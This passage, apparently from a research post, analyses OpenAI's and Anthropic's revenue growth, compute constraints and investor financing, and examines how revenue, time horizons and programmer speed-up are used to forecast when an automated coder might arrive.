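| 4 | 30 | 150 | – | 180 | 3.2-fold |
| 5 | 30 | 270 | 300 | 600 | 3.3-fold |
| 6 | 30 | 300 | 1,500 | 1,830 | 3.1-fold |

From year 3 onwards, total revenue looks like it is on a steady trend, slightly more than tripling each year. If nobody built a good office agent, revenue would grow only 1.7-fold in year 5 and 1.1-fold in year 6. But revenue up to year 4 is the same in both cases, so nobody could tell from revenue alone which case they were in.

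For revenue to keep tripling in the example, each market must also be ten times as large as the one before. If office agents could earn only $300 billion, the same as coding agents, growth would fall to 1.8-fold in year 5 and 1.5-fold in year 6, even with a steady supply of new abilities.

You and Bye suggest two thresholds that AI might cross next: carrying out large projects, and automating white-collar work outside coding. The second market is large enough for a few more years of tripling. Epoch AI values all the work that people could do remotely at roughly $22 trillion a year. If AI did all of that work and the AI companies kept a tenth of its value, they would earn $2.2 trillion a year. The two companies would reach that figure in mid-2029 if their revenue kept tripling. But *The story of AI giant Anthropic in three numbers* (The Irish Times, 2026) points out that the companies haven't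 yet found a product that sells as well outside coding as Claude Code does within it.

### What happened after ChatGPT

OpenAI has had one such growth spurt before. GPT-3, the model it sold before ChatGPT, earned at most tens of millions of dollars a year. ChatGPT and GPT-4 raised OpenAI's run rate more than tenfold, to $1 billion in 2023, and growth then slowed to threefold in 2024. You and Bye think coding agents may be repeating this pattern.

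Anthropic's monthly revenue growth fits that idea. It fell from 88% in February 2026 to 4% in September, according to calculations by Henry Blodget, a former Wall Street analyst cited by The Irish Times. If revenue grew 4% every month, it would be 1.6 times as large after a year. If it kept growing at October's rate of 14%, it would be 4.8 times as large.

After ChatGPT's first year, however, OpenAI's growth settled at about threefold a year for two years. The two companies' combined run rate has grown at a pace of 2.4-fold to 2.9-fold a year since August 2026. If coding agents follow ChatGPT's course, the slowdown may already be mostly over. But ChatGPT is only one precedent, and OpenAI was a much smaller company then.

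### Better models or more customers?

Revenue can grow because new models do things that old ones couldn't, which You and Bye call *progress*, or because more people use what already exists, which they call *diffusion*. Progress can keep adding revenue as long as models keep improving, but diffusion slows after a few years because the seller runs out of new customers.

You and Bye expect that diffusion would keep revenue growing for a while even if all progress stopped. They argue that if the models and revenue both keep improving quickly until August 2027, and combined revenue passes $300 billion, AI would eventually become a trillion-dollar industry without any further progress. Diffusion alone would then have to roughly triple revenue.

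Paid use of AI clearly has room to grow. ChatGPT had about 100 million paying customers in the third quarter of 2026, or only 8.5% of its weekly users, according to PYMNTS. Anthropic's large customers are also adopting more of its products. Financial Express reports that over half of those spending at least $100,000 a year used both its developer platform and at least one of its own applications in the third quarter, up from around 30% at the end of 2025.

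Azhar (2026), in *Anthropic's S-1 in seven charts*, thinks new models are the key to Anthropic's growth because they bring in most of its revenue. But customers usually switch to the newest model if it costs no more, even if they would have paid just as much for the old one. Anthropic's 900% retention doesn't show whether new models caused the growth either, since a bank that increases its spending a hundredfold by going from ten engineers using Claude to a thousand might have done so with last year's model.

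Price cuts make the causes even harder to separate. When investors worried about its cheaper models, Anthropic pointed out that its revenue had grown after it cut the price of a model launched in November 2025. But coding agents also became much more useful around that time, so revenue would probably have risen without the cut.

OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn is somewhat better evidence that growth depends on progress in AI. When its newest model disappointed customers, wider adoption of its existing products wasn't enough to keep sales rising, even though more than 90% of ChatGPT's users had yet to pay for anything. But Anthropic grew strongly in October, so OpenAI may have lost some sales because customers preferred a rival's model. That can happen even while AI as a whole is improving.

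### Tripling until it reaches the world economy

OpenAI and Anthropic were earning at a combined rate of about $105 billion a year in August 2026. If this tripled every year, it would be $315 billion in August 2027 and $945 billion in August 2028, and would pass $1 trillion a few weeks later. World output was $118 trillion in 2025, according to Mint, or about 1,120 times $105 billion. The number of years of tripling needed to grow that much is:

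ln 1,120 / ln 3 = 7.02 / 1.10 = 6.4

You and Bye call their own similar calculation very naive. Revenue also differs from a country's output, which leaves out what firms pay one another for supplies. The calculation is still useful for showing a limit on how long revenue can grow this fast. By August 2031 the two companies would have over $25 trillion a year in revenue, more than the $22.5 trillion that the research firm IDC expects AI's economic impact to total over all the years to 2031. Anthropic cites IDC's estimate in its prospectus as probably too low.

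The results are very different if growth slows each year. In one model of this, revenue triples in the first year, and the exponent of growth then shrinks by a fixed share *s* every year. The yearly multiples are then 3, 3^(1 − *s*), 3^((1 − *s*)²) and so on. The exponents add up to 1/*s*, so total growth can never exceed a factor of 3^(1/*s*).

If the exponent shrinks by 20% a year, that limit is 3⁵, or 243-fold, which would bring revenue to about $26 trillion. If it shrinks by 50% a year, the limit is 3², or ninefold, and revenue never reaches $1 trillion. The last row of the table follows You and Bye's description of a normal slowdown, in which growth falls from threefold to twofold, then to 50%, then to the 20–30% of a mature technology giant (the table uses 25%).

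| Slowdown | Yearly multiples | August 2028 | August 2032 | Passes $1 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 3, 3, 3, 3 … | $945 billion | $77 trillion | September 2028 |
| 10% a year | 3, 2.7, 2.4, 2.2 … | $850 billion | $18 trillion | Late 2028 |
| 20% a year | 3, 2.4, 2.0, 1.8 … | $760 billion | $6 trillion | Early 2029 |
| 50% a year | 3, 1.7, 1.3, 1.1 … | $550 billion | $0.9 trillion | Never |
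| Normal slowdown | 3, 2, 1.5, 1.25 … | $630 billion | $1.8 trillion | Late 2029 |

The highest path is only 1.7 times the lowest in August 2028, but more than 80 times four years later. Small differences in how quickly growth slows matter far more than the exact starting figure, and they are hard to measure with a year or two of noisy data.

All five paths assume that revenue triples between August 2026 and August 2027. To match that, the two companies would have to grow from about $131 billion at the end of October at a pace of nearly 2.9-fold a year, which is at the top of the range for their growth since August. Anthropic expects its growth to slow, possibly significantly, according to Parekh (2026), in *AI*.

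### How compute limits sales

An AI company can't sell more tokens than its chips can produce. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) describes a rough model in which the number of tokens the world could serve grows three- to fourfold a year, while demand grows about tenfold. If both figures are right, many customers will have to go without or pay more. By May 2026, prices for renting AI chips had already risen by about 30% that year. Axios' *AI's compute wars* (2026) concluded in April that the industry wasn't buying enough compute to meet full demand, despite record investment.

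Anthropic has exceeded this limit by earning more from each dollar of compute. By Parekh's figures, its revenue in the second quarter of 2026 was nearly 15 times that of a year earlier, while its compute costs were only four times as high. Revenue per dollar of compute rose 3.7-fold, which accounts for about half of the growth on a logarithmic scale. Another 3.7-fold rise would require compute costs to fall from 48% of revenue to 13%, which is hard to imagine while the company is trying to train better models.

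Anthropic's revenue per dollar of compute has already begun to fall, from $2.08 in the second quarter to about $1.70 in the third. Its compute spending rose from about $5.6 billion to nearly $10 billion over the same period, according to Epoch AI's *Leading AI companies*. Anthropic could increase sales by moving chips from research to serving customers, which took less than a third of its compute budget in the first half of the year. Moving all of them would at most triple its sales once, and it would leave nothing for research.

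In the long run, revenue probably can't grow much faster than compute. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic's compute spending is growing fourfold a year and OpenAI's threefold, so revenue could keep tripling each year for now.

Epoch AI's *Frontier labs don't use most AI compute (yet)* (2026) estimates how long the two companies can keep outgrowing the rest of the industry. The two companies used about 15 to 20% of the world's working AI compute at the end of 2025. Starting from 20%, if they quadrupled their compute every year while the world's total tripled, their share would double in about two and a half years and reach 80% within five. After that, they could grow only as fast as the world builds chips and data centres.

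To keep compute growing fourfold a year at that point, the world would have to more than double its spending on chips and data centres every year. Epoch AI expects this spending to be perhaps $1 trillion in 2027 and thinks such growth would be feasible only if AI were already speeding up the economy dramatically.

Even the slower growth of the world's total compute is expensive to maintain. The large cloud companies have been increasing their investment by about 70% a year. At that rate, investment of $1 trillion in 2027 would grow to $4.9 trillion in 2030, about 4% of today's world output. Epoch AI expects a slowdown rather than a sudden stop, because the stock of compute would keep growing for years and chips would keep improving even if spending stopped rising.

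### Revenue that buys compute

Better models bring in more revenue, which pays for the compute to train still better models. This loop could keep growth high for longer than in an ordinary S-curve. Mowshowitz reads Anthropic's prospectus as a plan for Claude to eventually do all the work of improving Claude.

Investors speed up the loop by paying for compute before customers do. Epoch AI's *Will financing bottleneck AI compute?* (2026) judged in August that money was unlikely to be the immediate limit on compute, using Anthropic as its example. Anthropic then raised $81 billion in its share sale and another $26 billion from companies including Nvidia and Google, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic’s Mega IPO Lives Up to Wall Street Hype*. The total of $107 billion is about one and a half times the $70.7 billion of commitments due in the twelve months from October 2026.

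The later commitments depend more on sales. Of Anthropic's $900.9 billion total, $451.6 billion falls due by the end of 2030, according to NDTV Profit's *Anthropic Run-Rate Revenue Jumps $10B To $81B*. About $381 billion of that falls due after the first twelve months, over three and a quarter years, or $117 billion a year. If Anthropic kept earning $1.70 per dollar of compute, its revenue would need to average about $200 billion a year over that period.

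Anthropic could reach that average by growing about 1.4-fold a year from October's pace. It will surely sign more contracts, and it may want a better ratio of revenue to compute. But a company expecting a fairly normal slowdown could also make commitments of this size, so they are weak evidence that Anthropic expects its revenue to keep tripling.

The loop can also work in reverse. If revenue falls short, a company has to buy less compute, its models improve more slowly, and customers have less reason to spend more. Epoch AI warned in 2025 that if OpenAI missed its projections, it would at least have to scale back its data centres, and that other companies had made large bets on its success. Several earlier technology booms ended badly because the returns came too late to repay the debt, even though the technology eventually proved valuable.

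## Can revenue tell us when coding will be automated?

In August 2026 the AI Futures Project began using revenue to estimate when the first automated coder will arrive. At the growth rates its forecasters assume, the leading AI company's revenue would reach $500 billion a year by the autumn of 2027 and $2 trillion a year by the middle of 2028. Nobody knows at which of those revenue levels, if either, an automated coder would arrive. If revenue only triples each year, the company would reach the first level about nine months later and the second about 14 months later.

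### How the method works

*Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead, 2026) relates revenue to the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI), Epoch AI's single score for a model's ability. Epoch AI uses results from many benchmarks to estimate each model's ability and each benchmark's difficulty together, so it can compare models tested on different benchmarks. A single benchmark stops being useful once the best models get nearly everything right, but the index can keep rising as long as harder benchmarks exist. Its zero point is arbitrary, so only differences between scores are meaningful. In August the AI Futures Project put the current score at 161, rising by about 15 points a year.

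The method has three steps:

1. Fit an exponential curve to the leading AI developer's run rate as a function of ECI.
2. Guess what that company's run rate will be when it has just built an automated coder.
3. Find the ECI score at which the curve reaches that run rate, and use a forecast of ECI to turn the score into a date.

By the AI Futures Project's estimate, revenue has so far grown tenfold for every 15 ECI points. If the run rate is *R*₀ at a score of *E*₀, then at a score of *E* it is:

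*R* = *R*₀ × 10^((*E* − *E*₀)/15)

Anthropic's run rate was $65 billion at the end of July 2026. If the score at that time was 161, the formula gives a run rate of $650 billion at a score of 176, which the best models would reach a year later.

Epoch AI based its own extrapolations on the calendar. Using ECI instead lets the revenue forecast respond to the pace of AI progress. If data centre construction slows, ECI and revenue both rise more slowly, and if AI speeds up its own development, both rise faster. As long as ECI rises at a steady 15 points a year, the two approaches give the same dates.

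The forecasters don't expect tenfold growth to last. They think Anthropic will slow down soon, and their central estimates of the current growth rate are between fivefold and sevenfold a year. If ECI keeps rising by 15 points a year, sixfold growth means that revenue needs about 19 points to grow tenfold, not 15. With *k* for the points that a tenfold increase takes, *v* for the points gained each year and *T* for the threshold, the waiting time is:

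years to threshold = (*k* / *v*) × log₁₀(*T* / *R*₀)

### Choosing a threshold

The forecasters have to guess the revenue threshold because no company has built an automated coder yet. An earlier post on the same model, *AI Futures timelines and takeoff model Dec 2025 update* (2025), said it was unclear what level of revenue would correspond to artificial general intelligence.

Suppose employers worldwide spend $2 trillion a year on programmers (an invented figure), and AI takes over all of that work. If competition holds the price to a tenth of what the programmers cost, AI companies earn $200 billion a year. If they can charge half, they earn $1 trillion. The revenue that would correspond to full automation of coding therefore varies by a factor of five, even with the same technology. Sales outside programming would raise either figure, and the leading company would get only part of the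 total.

The table uses illustrative thresholds, not the forecasters' own, and starts from $65 billion at the end of July 2026. The fit implies tenfold growth, and sixfold is the middle of the forecasters' range. Anthropic's run rate grew at an annual rate of about 2.4-fold between the end of July and the end of October.

| Growth per year | $500 billion | $1 trillion | $2 trillion |
|---|---|---|---|
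| 10-fold | 0.9 years (June 2027) | 1.2 years (October 2027) | 1.5 years (January 2028) |
| 6-fold | 1.1 years (September 2027) | 1.5 years (February 2028) | 1.9 years (June 2028) |
| 3-fold | 1.9 years (June 2028) | 2.5 years (January 2029) | 3.1 years (September 2029) |
| 2.4-fold | 2.3 years (November 2028) | 3.1 years (September 2029) | 3.9 years (June 2030) |

Kokotajlo's threshold is probably near the lower end of this range. His median date for an automated coder is November 2027, and he says all three of his methods gave nearly the same date. At fivefold to sevenfold growth, a company with a starting run rate of $65 billion would reach roughly $550 billion to $850 billion by then. The figure would be higher if he expects AI to speed up its own development before then.

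Revenue has a limited effect on the final forecasts. Each forecaster uses a weighted mixture of the three methods, with the most weight on the one based on how much AI speeds up programmers. That method has a weight of 49.9% in Kokotajlo's forecast, according to text from the model's website that a reader quoted under the AI Futures Project's post. Revenue and the third method, time horizons, make up the rest. If their weights were equal, moving the revenue-based date by a year would move his average date by about three months.

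### Which input matters most?

The starting revenue affects the dates least. Subtracting cloud fees from Anthropic's run rate, even at the larger estimate of 17%, delays every date by just over a month at sixfold growth. The threshold has a larger effect, since raising it from $500 billion to $2 trillion adds nine months at sixfold growth and 15 months at threefold growth.

The growth rate matters more than any other input because it is so uncertain. Within the forecasters' own range it makes little difference. For a threshold of $1 trillion, the dates at fivefold and sevenfold growth are less than four months apart. But that range may be too narrow. At Anthropic's pace since July, revenue would reach $1 trillion 19 months later than at sixfold growth, though October's pace of 4.8-fold a year is nearly back in the range. An error in the threshold also shifts the date more when growth is slow.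 Doubling the threshold adds less than five months at sixfold growth and more than nine at 2.4-fold.

Even without the weak summer, there is good reason to assume less than tenfold growth, because the fit describes Anthropic's revenue history better than the leading company's. Between the end of 2024, when OpenAI led, and the end of July 2026, when Anthropic did, the leader's run rate grew about 4.5-fold a year, slightly less than the forecasters assume. If ECI rose by 15 points a year over that period, a tenfold increase in the leader's run rate corresponded to a rise of about 23 ECI points.

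All of these dates assume constant growth. Suppose instead that revenue grows sixfold in the first year and the growth exponent then halves every year, giving yearly multiples of 6, 2.4, 1.6, 1.3 and so on. Revenue reaches $500 billion after 1.3 years, only two months later than with constant growth. But it takes 4.6 years to reach $2 trillion, compared with 1.9 years under constant growth, and never passes $2.3 trillion. How long fast growth lasts therefore matters mainly to forecasters with a high threshold.

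The rate of ECI growth is also uncertain. In November METR, a research organisation that measures AI capabilities, reported that Anthropic had been gaining ECI points about twice as fast since October 2025 as before, according to Mowshowitz's *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027*. At 30 points a year, the fit implies that revenue would grow a hundredfold every year, but Anthropic's quarterly revenue grew about twelvefold in the year to the third quarter of 2026.

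This is partly because METR's estimate includes models that Anthropic uses internally but hasn't released, and customers can't pay for those. The first automated coder would probably also exist inside a company before it went on sale, so the revenue method could give too late a date if companies keep their best models to themselves for longer.

The fit may also need revising. Epoch AI switched to a Bayesian model to calculate the index in November 2026, so the relation between points and revenue may have changed since August.

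### Revenue can change when ability doesn't

The AI Futures Project warns that revenue also depends on how much of its compute a company uses to serve customers, and on its profit margins. Suppose a company spends $40 billion a year on compute, uses 30% of it to serve customers and earns $5 in revenue for each dollar of that compute. Its revenue is $60 billion. If it raises the share to 45% and can sell the extra capacity at the same price, its revenue rises to $90 billion, although its models are no better. According to the August fit, an increase of that size should require a gain of 2.6 ECI points. The company has also moved $6 billion of compute away from research and other uses, so its progress towards an automated coder may slow as its revenue rises.

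Much of Anthropic's growth up to the spring of 2026 came from higher margins, as its revenue per dollar of compute rose. If that ratio can't rise further and revenue grows only as fast as compute spending, about fourfold a year, revenue would take 1.5 years to reach $500 billion and 2.5 years to reach $2 trillion. But customers may pay more for each hour of computing because the model gets more done in that hour, and the fit should include any part of the increase that came from greater ability.

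The forecasters also say that revenue may not be an exponential function of ECI, even if everything else stays the same. A good fit to past data is weak evidence for an exponential relationship, because almost any two quantities that rise steadily for a few years will fit one. Revenue could jump when agents become reliable enough to work unsupervised. It could also lag behind ability if several companies sell equally good models and compete on price, as one reader of the AI Futures Project's post pointed out.

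Another reader trusted revenue least of the three methods because much of the money comes from trial projects and from compute deals that suppliers finance. The point about trial projects fits poorly with Anthropic's accounts, since its existing business customers paid about nine times as much as they had a year before. A simpler and more convincing objection from the comments is that an AI company can sell much more without getting much closer to AI that works without human programmers. Employers would pay a great deal for a tool that doubled every programmer's output, but they would still need the programmers.

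### The other two methods

The AI Futures Project originally used *time horizons* to forecast when automated coders would arrive. A model's time horizon is the length of the tasks it can complete with a given reliability, often 50%, measured by how long they take a skilled person. The forecasters extrapolate this length until it seems long enough for an automated coder. They aren't sure what length that is, or whether any finite length would be enough.

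They also disagree with others about whether each doubling of the time horizon will be easier than the last. METR's *A simpler AI timelines model predicts 99% AI R&D automation in ~2032* (2026) found that changing the one parameter for this could move the predicted arrival of the automated coder from 2028 to 2049, so the method can be made to agree with almost any other.

The forecasters' favourite method uses the speed-up that AI gives to programmers at the leading companies, which they call *uplift*. A speed-up of 1 means that AI makes no difference, so they extrapolate the speed-up minus 1. Kokotajlo's central estimates are that programmers now work twice as fast with AI, that the gain doubles every five months, and that an automated coder corresponds to a speed-up of 20. The gain therefore has to grow from 1 to 19:

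log₂ 19 × 5 months = 4.25 × 5 = 21 months

Counting from August 2026, that gives May 2028, the date that Lifland and colleagues report for this simple version.

The current speed-up from AI is hard to measure. In an April 2026 survey, Anthropic's employees reported an average speed-up of fourfold, while a METR study measured 1.04-fold to 1.2-fold. METR thinks its figures are too low because people who expected AI to help were less likely to take part. Kokotajlo treats 1.04 as roughly a lower bound. Using that figure and leaving his other estimates unchanged would delay his predicted date for the automated coder to about April 2030.

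Time horizons and programmer surveys both measure coding ability more directly than revenue does. Revenue is a more reliable starting figure, because companies have to account for it and an employee's optimism about AI doesn't increase it. But the revenue level at which coding would be automated is at least as much a guess as the equivalent time horizon.

### Is it reassuring that the methods agree?

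Kokotajlo was struck that time horizons, coding speed-up and revenue gave "basically the same answer". He says he guessed the parameters without working out the dates in his head, so the agreement made him slightly more confident in his forecast. The AI Futures Project calls the agreement somewhat encouraging but admits that its forecasters may have been unconsciously biased towards confirming their existing views. They tried not to look at the results while choosing parameters, but Lifland saw the results of the simple speed-up model before setting his parameters for the full one.

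The agreement carries some weight because the data come from different sources. Mistakes in timing programming tasks don't affect Anthropic's accounts, and neither do exaggerated answers in a staff survey. The methods could also have given very different dates. If plausible revenue thresholds had given dates in the late 2030s, that would have been a good reason to doubt the other two methods.

But all three use the same model of AI progress to predict growth in *effective compute*, meaning training compute adjusted for improvements in software. Each one only sets how much effective compute an automated coder requires. If growth in computing capacity or software progress is slower than the model assumes, all three dates will be too early.

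Coding agents also improved quickly in early 2026, which raised time horizons, reported speed-ups and Anthropic's revenue at about the same time. If this rapid improvement was temporary, it would have biased all three methods in the same direction.

Agreement among the three methods is much weaker evidence if they share errors. Suppose the date from each method is typically wrong by two years. Averaging the three dates reduces the typical error to 1.2 years if the errors are unrelated, but only to 1.9 years if they have a correlation of 0.8. The 0.8 is only an example, but given how much the methods share, a high correlation seems more likely than a low one.

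All three methods also assume that a smooth trend will lead to the point where companies no longer need programmers. A reader questioned this assumption for the speed-up method. If AI instantly does 95% of the work on every project and people do the rest, projects finish 20 times as fast, which is Kokotajlo's figure for an automated coder. But a company without programmers would finish nothing, because nobody would do the last 5%. Someone replied in the comments that AI will gradually take over the work until it can do all of it, so the speed-up is a reasonable guide to how close that point is. This may be right, but the agreement between the methods doesn't support it, because revenue and time horizons could also rise for years while a small part of the work still needed people.

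The forecasters' dates vary much more than the dates from Kokotajlo's methods. Their median dates for an automated coder, assuming that nobody deliberately slows development, are November 2027 for Kokotajlo, January 2029 for Halstead and January 2030 for Lifland. Some of the difference comes from adjustments they made after running the model. Lifland, for example, chose later dates to allow for mistakes in the model and a possible shortage of training data. Still, the medians are up to 26 months apart even though the forecasters had the same three methods and much the same evidence, which suggests that the date depends heavily on who chooses the inputs.

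Kokotajlo also cites a fourth estimate, in which an automated coder arrives in mid-2027 if events continue at 75% of the pace of AI 2027, or in early 2028 if they continue at 60%. This estimate is even less independent, because the AI Futures Project has used revenue as one of its measures of that pace.

The agreement didn't prevent a surprise less than three months later. METR's November report implied a speed-up in AI progress to which even Kokotajlo's version of the model had given less than a 4% chance, as Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) acknowledge in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*.

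## What revenue paths do short and long timelines imply?

Someone who expects AI to automate AI research by 2028 and someone who expects this to take until the 2040s could both expect OpenAI and Anthropic to end 2027 at a combined run rate of about $350 billion. Most of the difference between their revenue forecasts comes after 2027, because they disagree about what happens once AI can do research. Some people with short timelines could expect less revenue in 2027 than people with long ones, because a company that uses its chips for research has fewer left to serve customers.

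### How much does a company need to sell?

A company that wants to automate AI research has to pay for compute to train models, do experiments and run the automated researchers. The money can come from customers or investors. If it comes from customers, they needn't be spread across the economy; programmers alone might pay enough.

Write *C* for a company's yearly spending on compute, *s* for the share of that compute that serves customers, and *m* for the revenue it earns per dollar of compute serving customers:

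revenue = *m* × *s* × *C*

Sales cover the whole compute bill when *s* reaches 1/*m*. Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, gave the example of a company that spends $100 billion on compute in a February 2026 interview with the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel. The company uses half of the compute to serve customers, who pay $150 billion, and half to train new models, and it makes a $50 billion profit. Each dollar of compute used to serve customers brings in $3, so a third of the compute would have been enough to cover the bill. At the roughly $6 that Anthropic seems to have earned in the spring of 2026, a sixth would be enough, though staff and other costs raise the share somewhat.

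Some people who expect artificial general intelligence (AGI) soon see no conflict between that view and fairly modest revenue beforehand. They argue that revenue will keep growing two- to fourfold a year, mostly from programming and a few other areas where customers can adopt AI easily. They expect AI to then start speeding up research, its developer to move most of its compute to that work, and revenue to take off only afterwards. From $6.5 billion at the beginning of 2025, two- to fourfold annual growth would bring OpenAI and Anthropic's combined revenue to between $52 billion and $416 billion at the end of 2027. So far it has grown more than fourfold a year.

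In March 2025, Anthropic said it expected "powerful AI" by late 2026 or early 2027, meaning AI that matches or beats Nobel Prize winners in most fields and can run as millions of copies. *What's up with Anthropic predicting AGI by early 2027?*, a response from the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, describes what the 18 months before such AI might look like. It assumes that the model finishes training in March 2027 and works backwards, mainly by compressing the AI 2027 scenario to about 60% of its length.

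| Date | Speed-up of research engineers | What AI can usually do |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | 1.3-fold | – |
| March 2026 | 1.8-fold | Tasks that take an engineer a day |
| June 2026 | Almost 3-fold | Tasks that take two weeks |
| September 2026 | About 5-fold | Tasks that take many months |
| December 2026 | – | Virtually all research engineering |
| February 2027 | – | Virtually all AI research |

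None of these milestones is a revenue figure. Redwood's author thought this timeline only about 6% likely and separately expected AI company revenue of around $100 billion a year by May 2027. In AI 2027, the leading company's revenue is $100 billion in the middle of 2027, when AI is already taking over research. The two figures are nearly the same, for almost the same date, even though Redwood's author doubted that AGI would arrive by early 2027 and AI 2027 describes superhuman AI that year. The comparison is loose because Redwood doesn't say which companies it counts.

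### Revenue triples, then jumps

AI 2027 follows the simplest short-timeline path, in which revenue roughly triples each year until AI automates research, then grows even faster. Eli Lifland, who co-wrote the scenario, told Filan in *Eli Lifland on AI 2027* that its AI mostly gets better at coding through the end of 2026. The AI approaches full automation of coding in early 2027, and takes about another year to become much better than the best humans at every mental task. Robots and factories follow in 2028. Customers therefore have little time to pay for the new abilities before the scenario's economy changes completely.

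A jump in revenue is harder than a jump in ability, because a company can't build data centres overnight. Suppose a company spends $200 billion a year on compute, uses half of that compute to serve customers, and earns $6 for each dollar spent on that half. Its revenue is then $600 billion. To earn $2 trillion with the same chips, it would have to earn $20 per dollar. Customers might pay that much if each chip did the work of several well-paid professionals, but only if no rival offered something nearly as good for less. If several companies automated research within a few months of one another, competition could give most of the gain to customers, and revenue would rise much less than the value of the work.

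### Revenue flattens while AI does research

A company that thinks it is close to automating research might use its compute for that work and put off sales. Its revenue could then stall while AI was advancing fastest.

The stall probably couldn't last long. If compute triples each year and revenue per dollar of serving compute stays the same, holding revenue flat means cutting customers' share of the compute from a third to a ninth after one year, and to less than 4% after two. In Dean's forecast, AI 2027's leading company still gives customers about 20% of its compute at the end of 2027, which is more than 20 times as much compute as they had in 2024, so revenue keeps rising. Experiments take 35%, making synthetic training data takes 20%, and running the AI researchers takes only 5 to 10%.

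The company could also keep its best model to itself and sell an older one. This would save little compute, but it would keep rivals from copying the new one and might avoid safety problems. Customers would probably leave quickly, since Anthropic earns most of its revenue from models less than about six months old. Redwood Research acknowledges that a company might keep powerful AI secret, but expects strong public evidence of it soon, because the company would probably release that model or a similar one shortly afterward.

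Anthropic could neglect its customers for a while, because the $107 billion it raised around its share sale exceeds its compute commitments for the following year. But this would be a large gamble. Amodei told Patel that companies don't spend everything on training because a company without revenue couldn't raise money or sign contracts for the next year's compute. He also expects diminishing returns, since raising research from 50% to 70% of the budget gives researchers only 1.4 times as much compute, and models improve roughly with the logarithm of compute. Patel replied that the returns to extra research might still be very large if AI geniuses were doing it.

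Flat revenue could also mean that customers don't want more AI. In that case, a company would have spare chips, cut its prices and order less compute. A company that had moved its chips to research would keep ordering more compute, and its customers would face high prices or limits on use. OpenAI's flat revenue in the autumn of 2026 looks more like weak demand, since reports attributed it to a poorly received model. Anthropic's use of Claude for its own work is a better place to look for a shift toward research. That use grew much faster than sales in 2026, but sales grew too, so Anthropic hadn't yet had to choose between them.

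### Investors pay and revenue lags

Investors can also pay for the compute while revenue catches up, as they already do to some extent at OpenAI. Epoch AI reports that OpenAI has committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple the 2025 amount, and will probably have revenue of about $35 billion that year.

The large cloud companies are spending far more. Windfall Trust's *AI firms are spending as if a boom is coming* describes a paper that puts the five largest companies' capital investment at $380 billion in 2025, $755 billion in 2026 and $1.09 trillion in 2027. The paper uses an economic model to estimate how large a boom would justify this spending. In the model, a boom makes capital more productive, so companies that expect one build data centres, and the amount they build shows how large a boom they expect.

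This method measures what companies believe, assuming they invest rationally. They could be wrong about the boom. They could also be building partly to keep up with rivals or to provide ordinary cloud services, in which case the method would overstate the boom they expect.

On this path, revenue might be unimpressive until AI can do research. But AI companies would need investors who are willing to wait, and investors usually want to see sales. A company that spent $200 billion on compute in a year when it earned $60 billion would need at least $140 billion from investors, more than Anthropic raised around its record share sale.

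### Why doesn't Anthropic buy more compute?

Patel asked Amodei why, if he expected powerful AI so soon, Anthropic wasn't buying far more compute. Amodei replied that AI able to do the work of a "country of geniuses" could arrive in one to two years. But he said he didn't know how many years after that the trillions in revenue would come, as Fortune (2026) also reported.

A company has to reserve data centres a year or two before it uses them, so it is betting on revenue it doesn't have yet. Amodei started from Anthropic's run rate of about $10 billion at the beginning of 2026. If that grew tenfold in each of the next two years, it would reach $1 trillion at the end of 2027, and Anthropic could commit to $1 trillion of compute a year, or $5 trillion over a typical five-year contract. But if revenue came to only $800 billion, he said, nothing could save the company from bankruptcy. Revenue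 would be $250 billion, a quarter of the yearly bill, if it grew fivefold each year, and $100 billion if the tenfold growth began a year late.

Buying too much compute is far more dangerous for a company than buying too little. A company that buys too little turns customers away and makes less progress on research, but it survives. Amodei said Anthropic had bought enough for "pretty strong upside worlds", though not enough for revenue to keep growing tenfold each year. Anthropic's revenue run rate could reach $100 billion by December 2026, which would make the tenfold forecast nearly right for the first year. This growth left the company short of compute.

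A cautious compute budget doesn't show that a company's managers have long timelines. A manager who thought powerful AI had a 50% chance of arriving in 2027 and a 50% chance of arriving in 2028 would have very short timelines, but buying enough compute for 2027 would still bankrupt the company if powerful AI came in 2028.

Patel was not fully convinced, saying Amodei's reasoning would suit someone who thought trillions of dollars in value were ten years away. Amodei disagreed. In the slowest case he found plausible, revenue reaches the low hundreds of billions by 2028, powerful AI arrives that year, and revenue takes two more years to reach the trillions. He seems to have meant the industry's revenue. If so, it has already reached the 2028 level, going by an estimate You and Bye cite of almost $200 billion a year in August 2026.

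### Is slow adoption an excuse?

The delay that worries Amodei comes from diffusion. A programmer can start using Claude Code in minutes. At a large company, lawyers and security staff have to approve it first, managers have to justify the cost, and someone has to plan how 3,000 developers will adopt it. Amodei says start-ups adopt new products many months before large companies do, even though large companies are adopting Claude Code unusually fast. He expects even powerful AI to increase revenue perhaps three- to fivefold a year, or tenfold at most, once revenue is in the hundreds of billions.

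Patel called diffusion an excuse for what the models can't do. He argued that employers pay people more than $50 trillion a year even though hiring is slow and risky. An AI could read a company's files in minutes, and an employer that had tested one copy could use as many more as it liked. He concluded that if the models could do the work, employers would adopt them faster than they hire people.

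Patel's argument works well for powerful AI, which could presumably handle much of its own installation and training, but less well for current models, which need people to set them up and check their work. A long delay, though, would be evidence that the models couldn't yet replace people. Someone with short timelines can explain a lag of a year or two between ability and revenue by slow purchasing, but that explanation is much less believable for a lag of five years.

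### GATE, a model of the whole economy

In 2025 Epoch AI published an economic model that follows these causes through the whole world economy. Epoch AI's *GATE* (2025), short for Growth and AI Transition Endogenous, has three linked parts:

1. Investment pays for chips and for research into better chips and software. Together these determine effective compute.
2. More effective compute for training lets AI do a larger share of the tasks in the economy. More compute for running the models provides more "digital workers" to do them.
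3. Digital workers, human workers, capital and natural resources produce the world's output, and part of that output pays for more investment in AI.

In Epoch AI's model, an imaginary planner decides each year how much the world invests and consumes, to make people as well off as possible over time. The planner foresees the gains from automation, so investment comes first and AI adds little to output for a while. Epoch AI says that investment in compute could exceed 10% of world output, about 50 times its level when the model came out.

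Potlogea and Ho (2025) report in *AI and explosive growth redux* that, in the model's default results, the best investment in AI for 2025 would have been $25 trillion, nearly a quarter of world output. World output would grow by 23% in 2027, compared with about 3% in a normal year. Potlogea and Ho, who worked on the model, call that growth forecast extremely unlikely to come true. The hosts of the podcast episode *Techno-prophets try macroeconomics* found the forecast very surprising.

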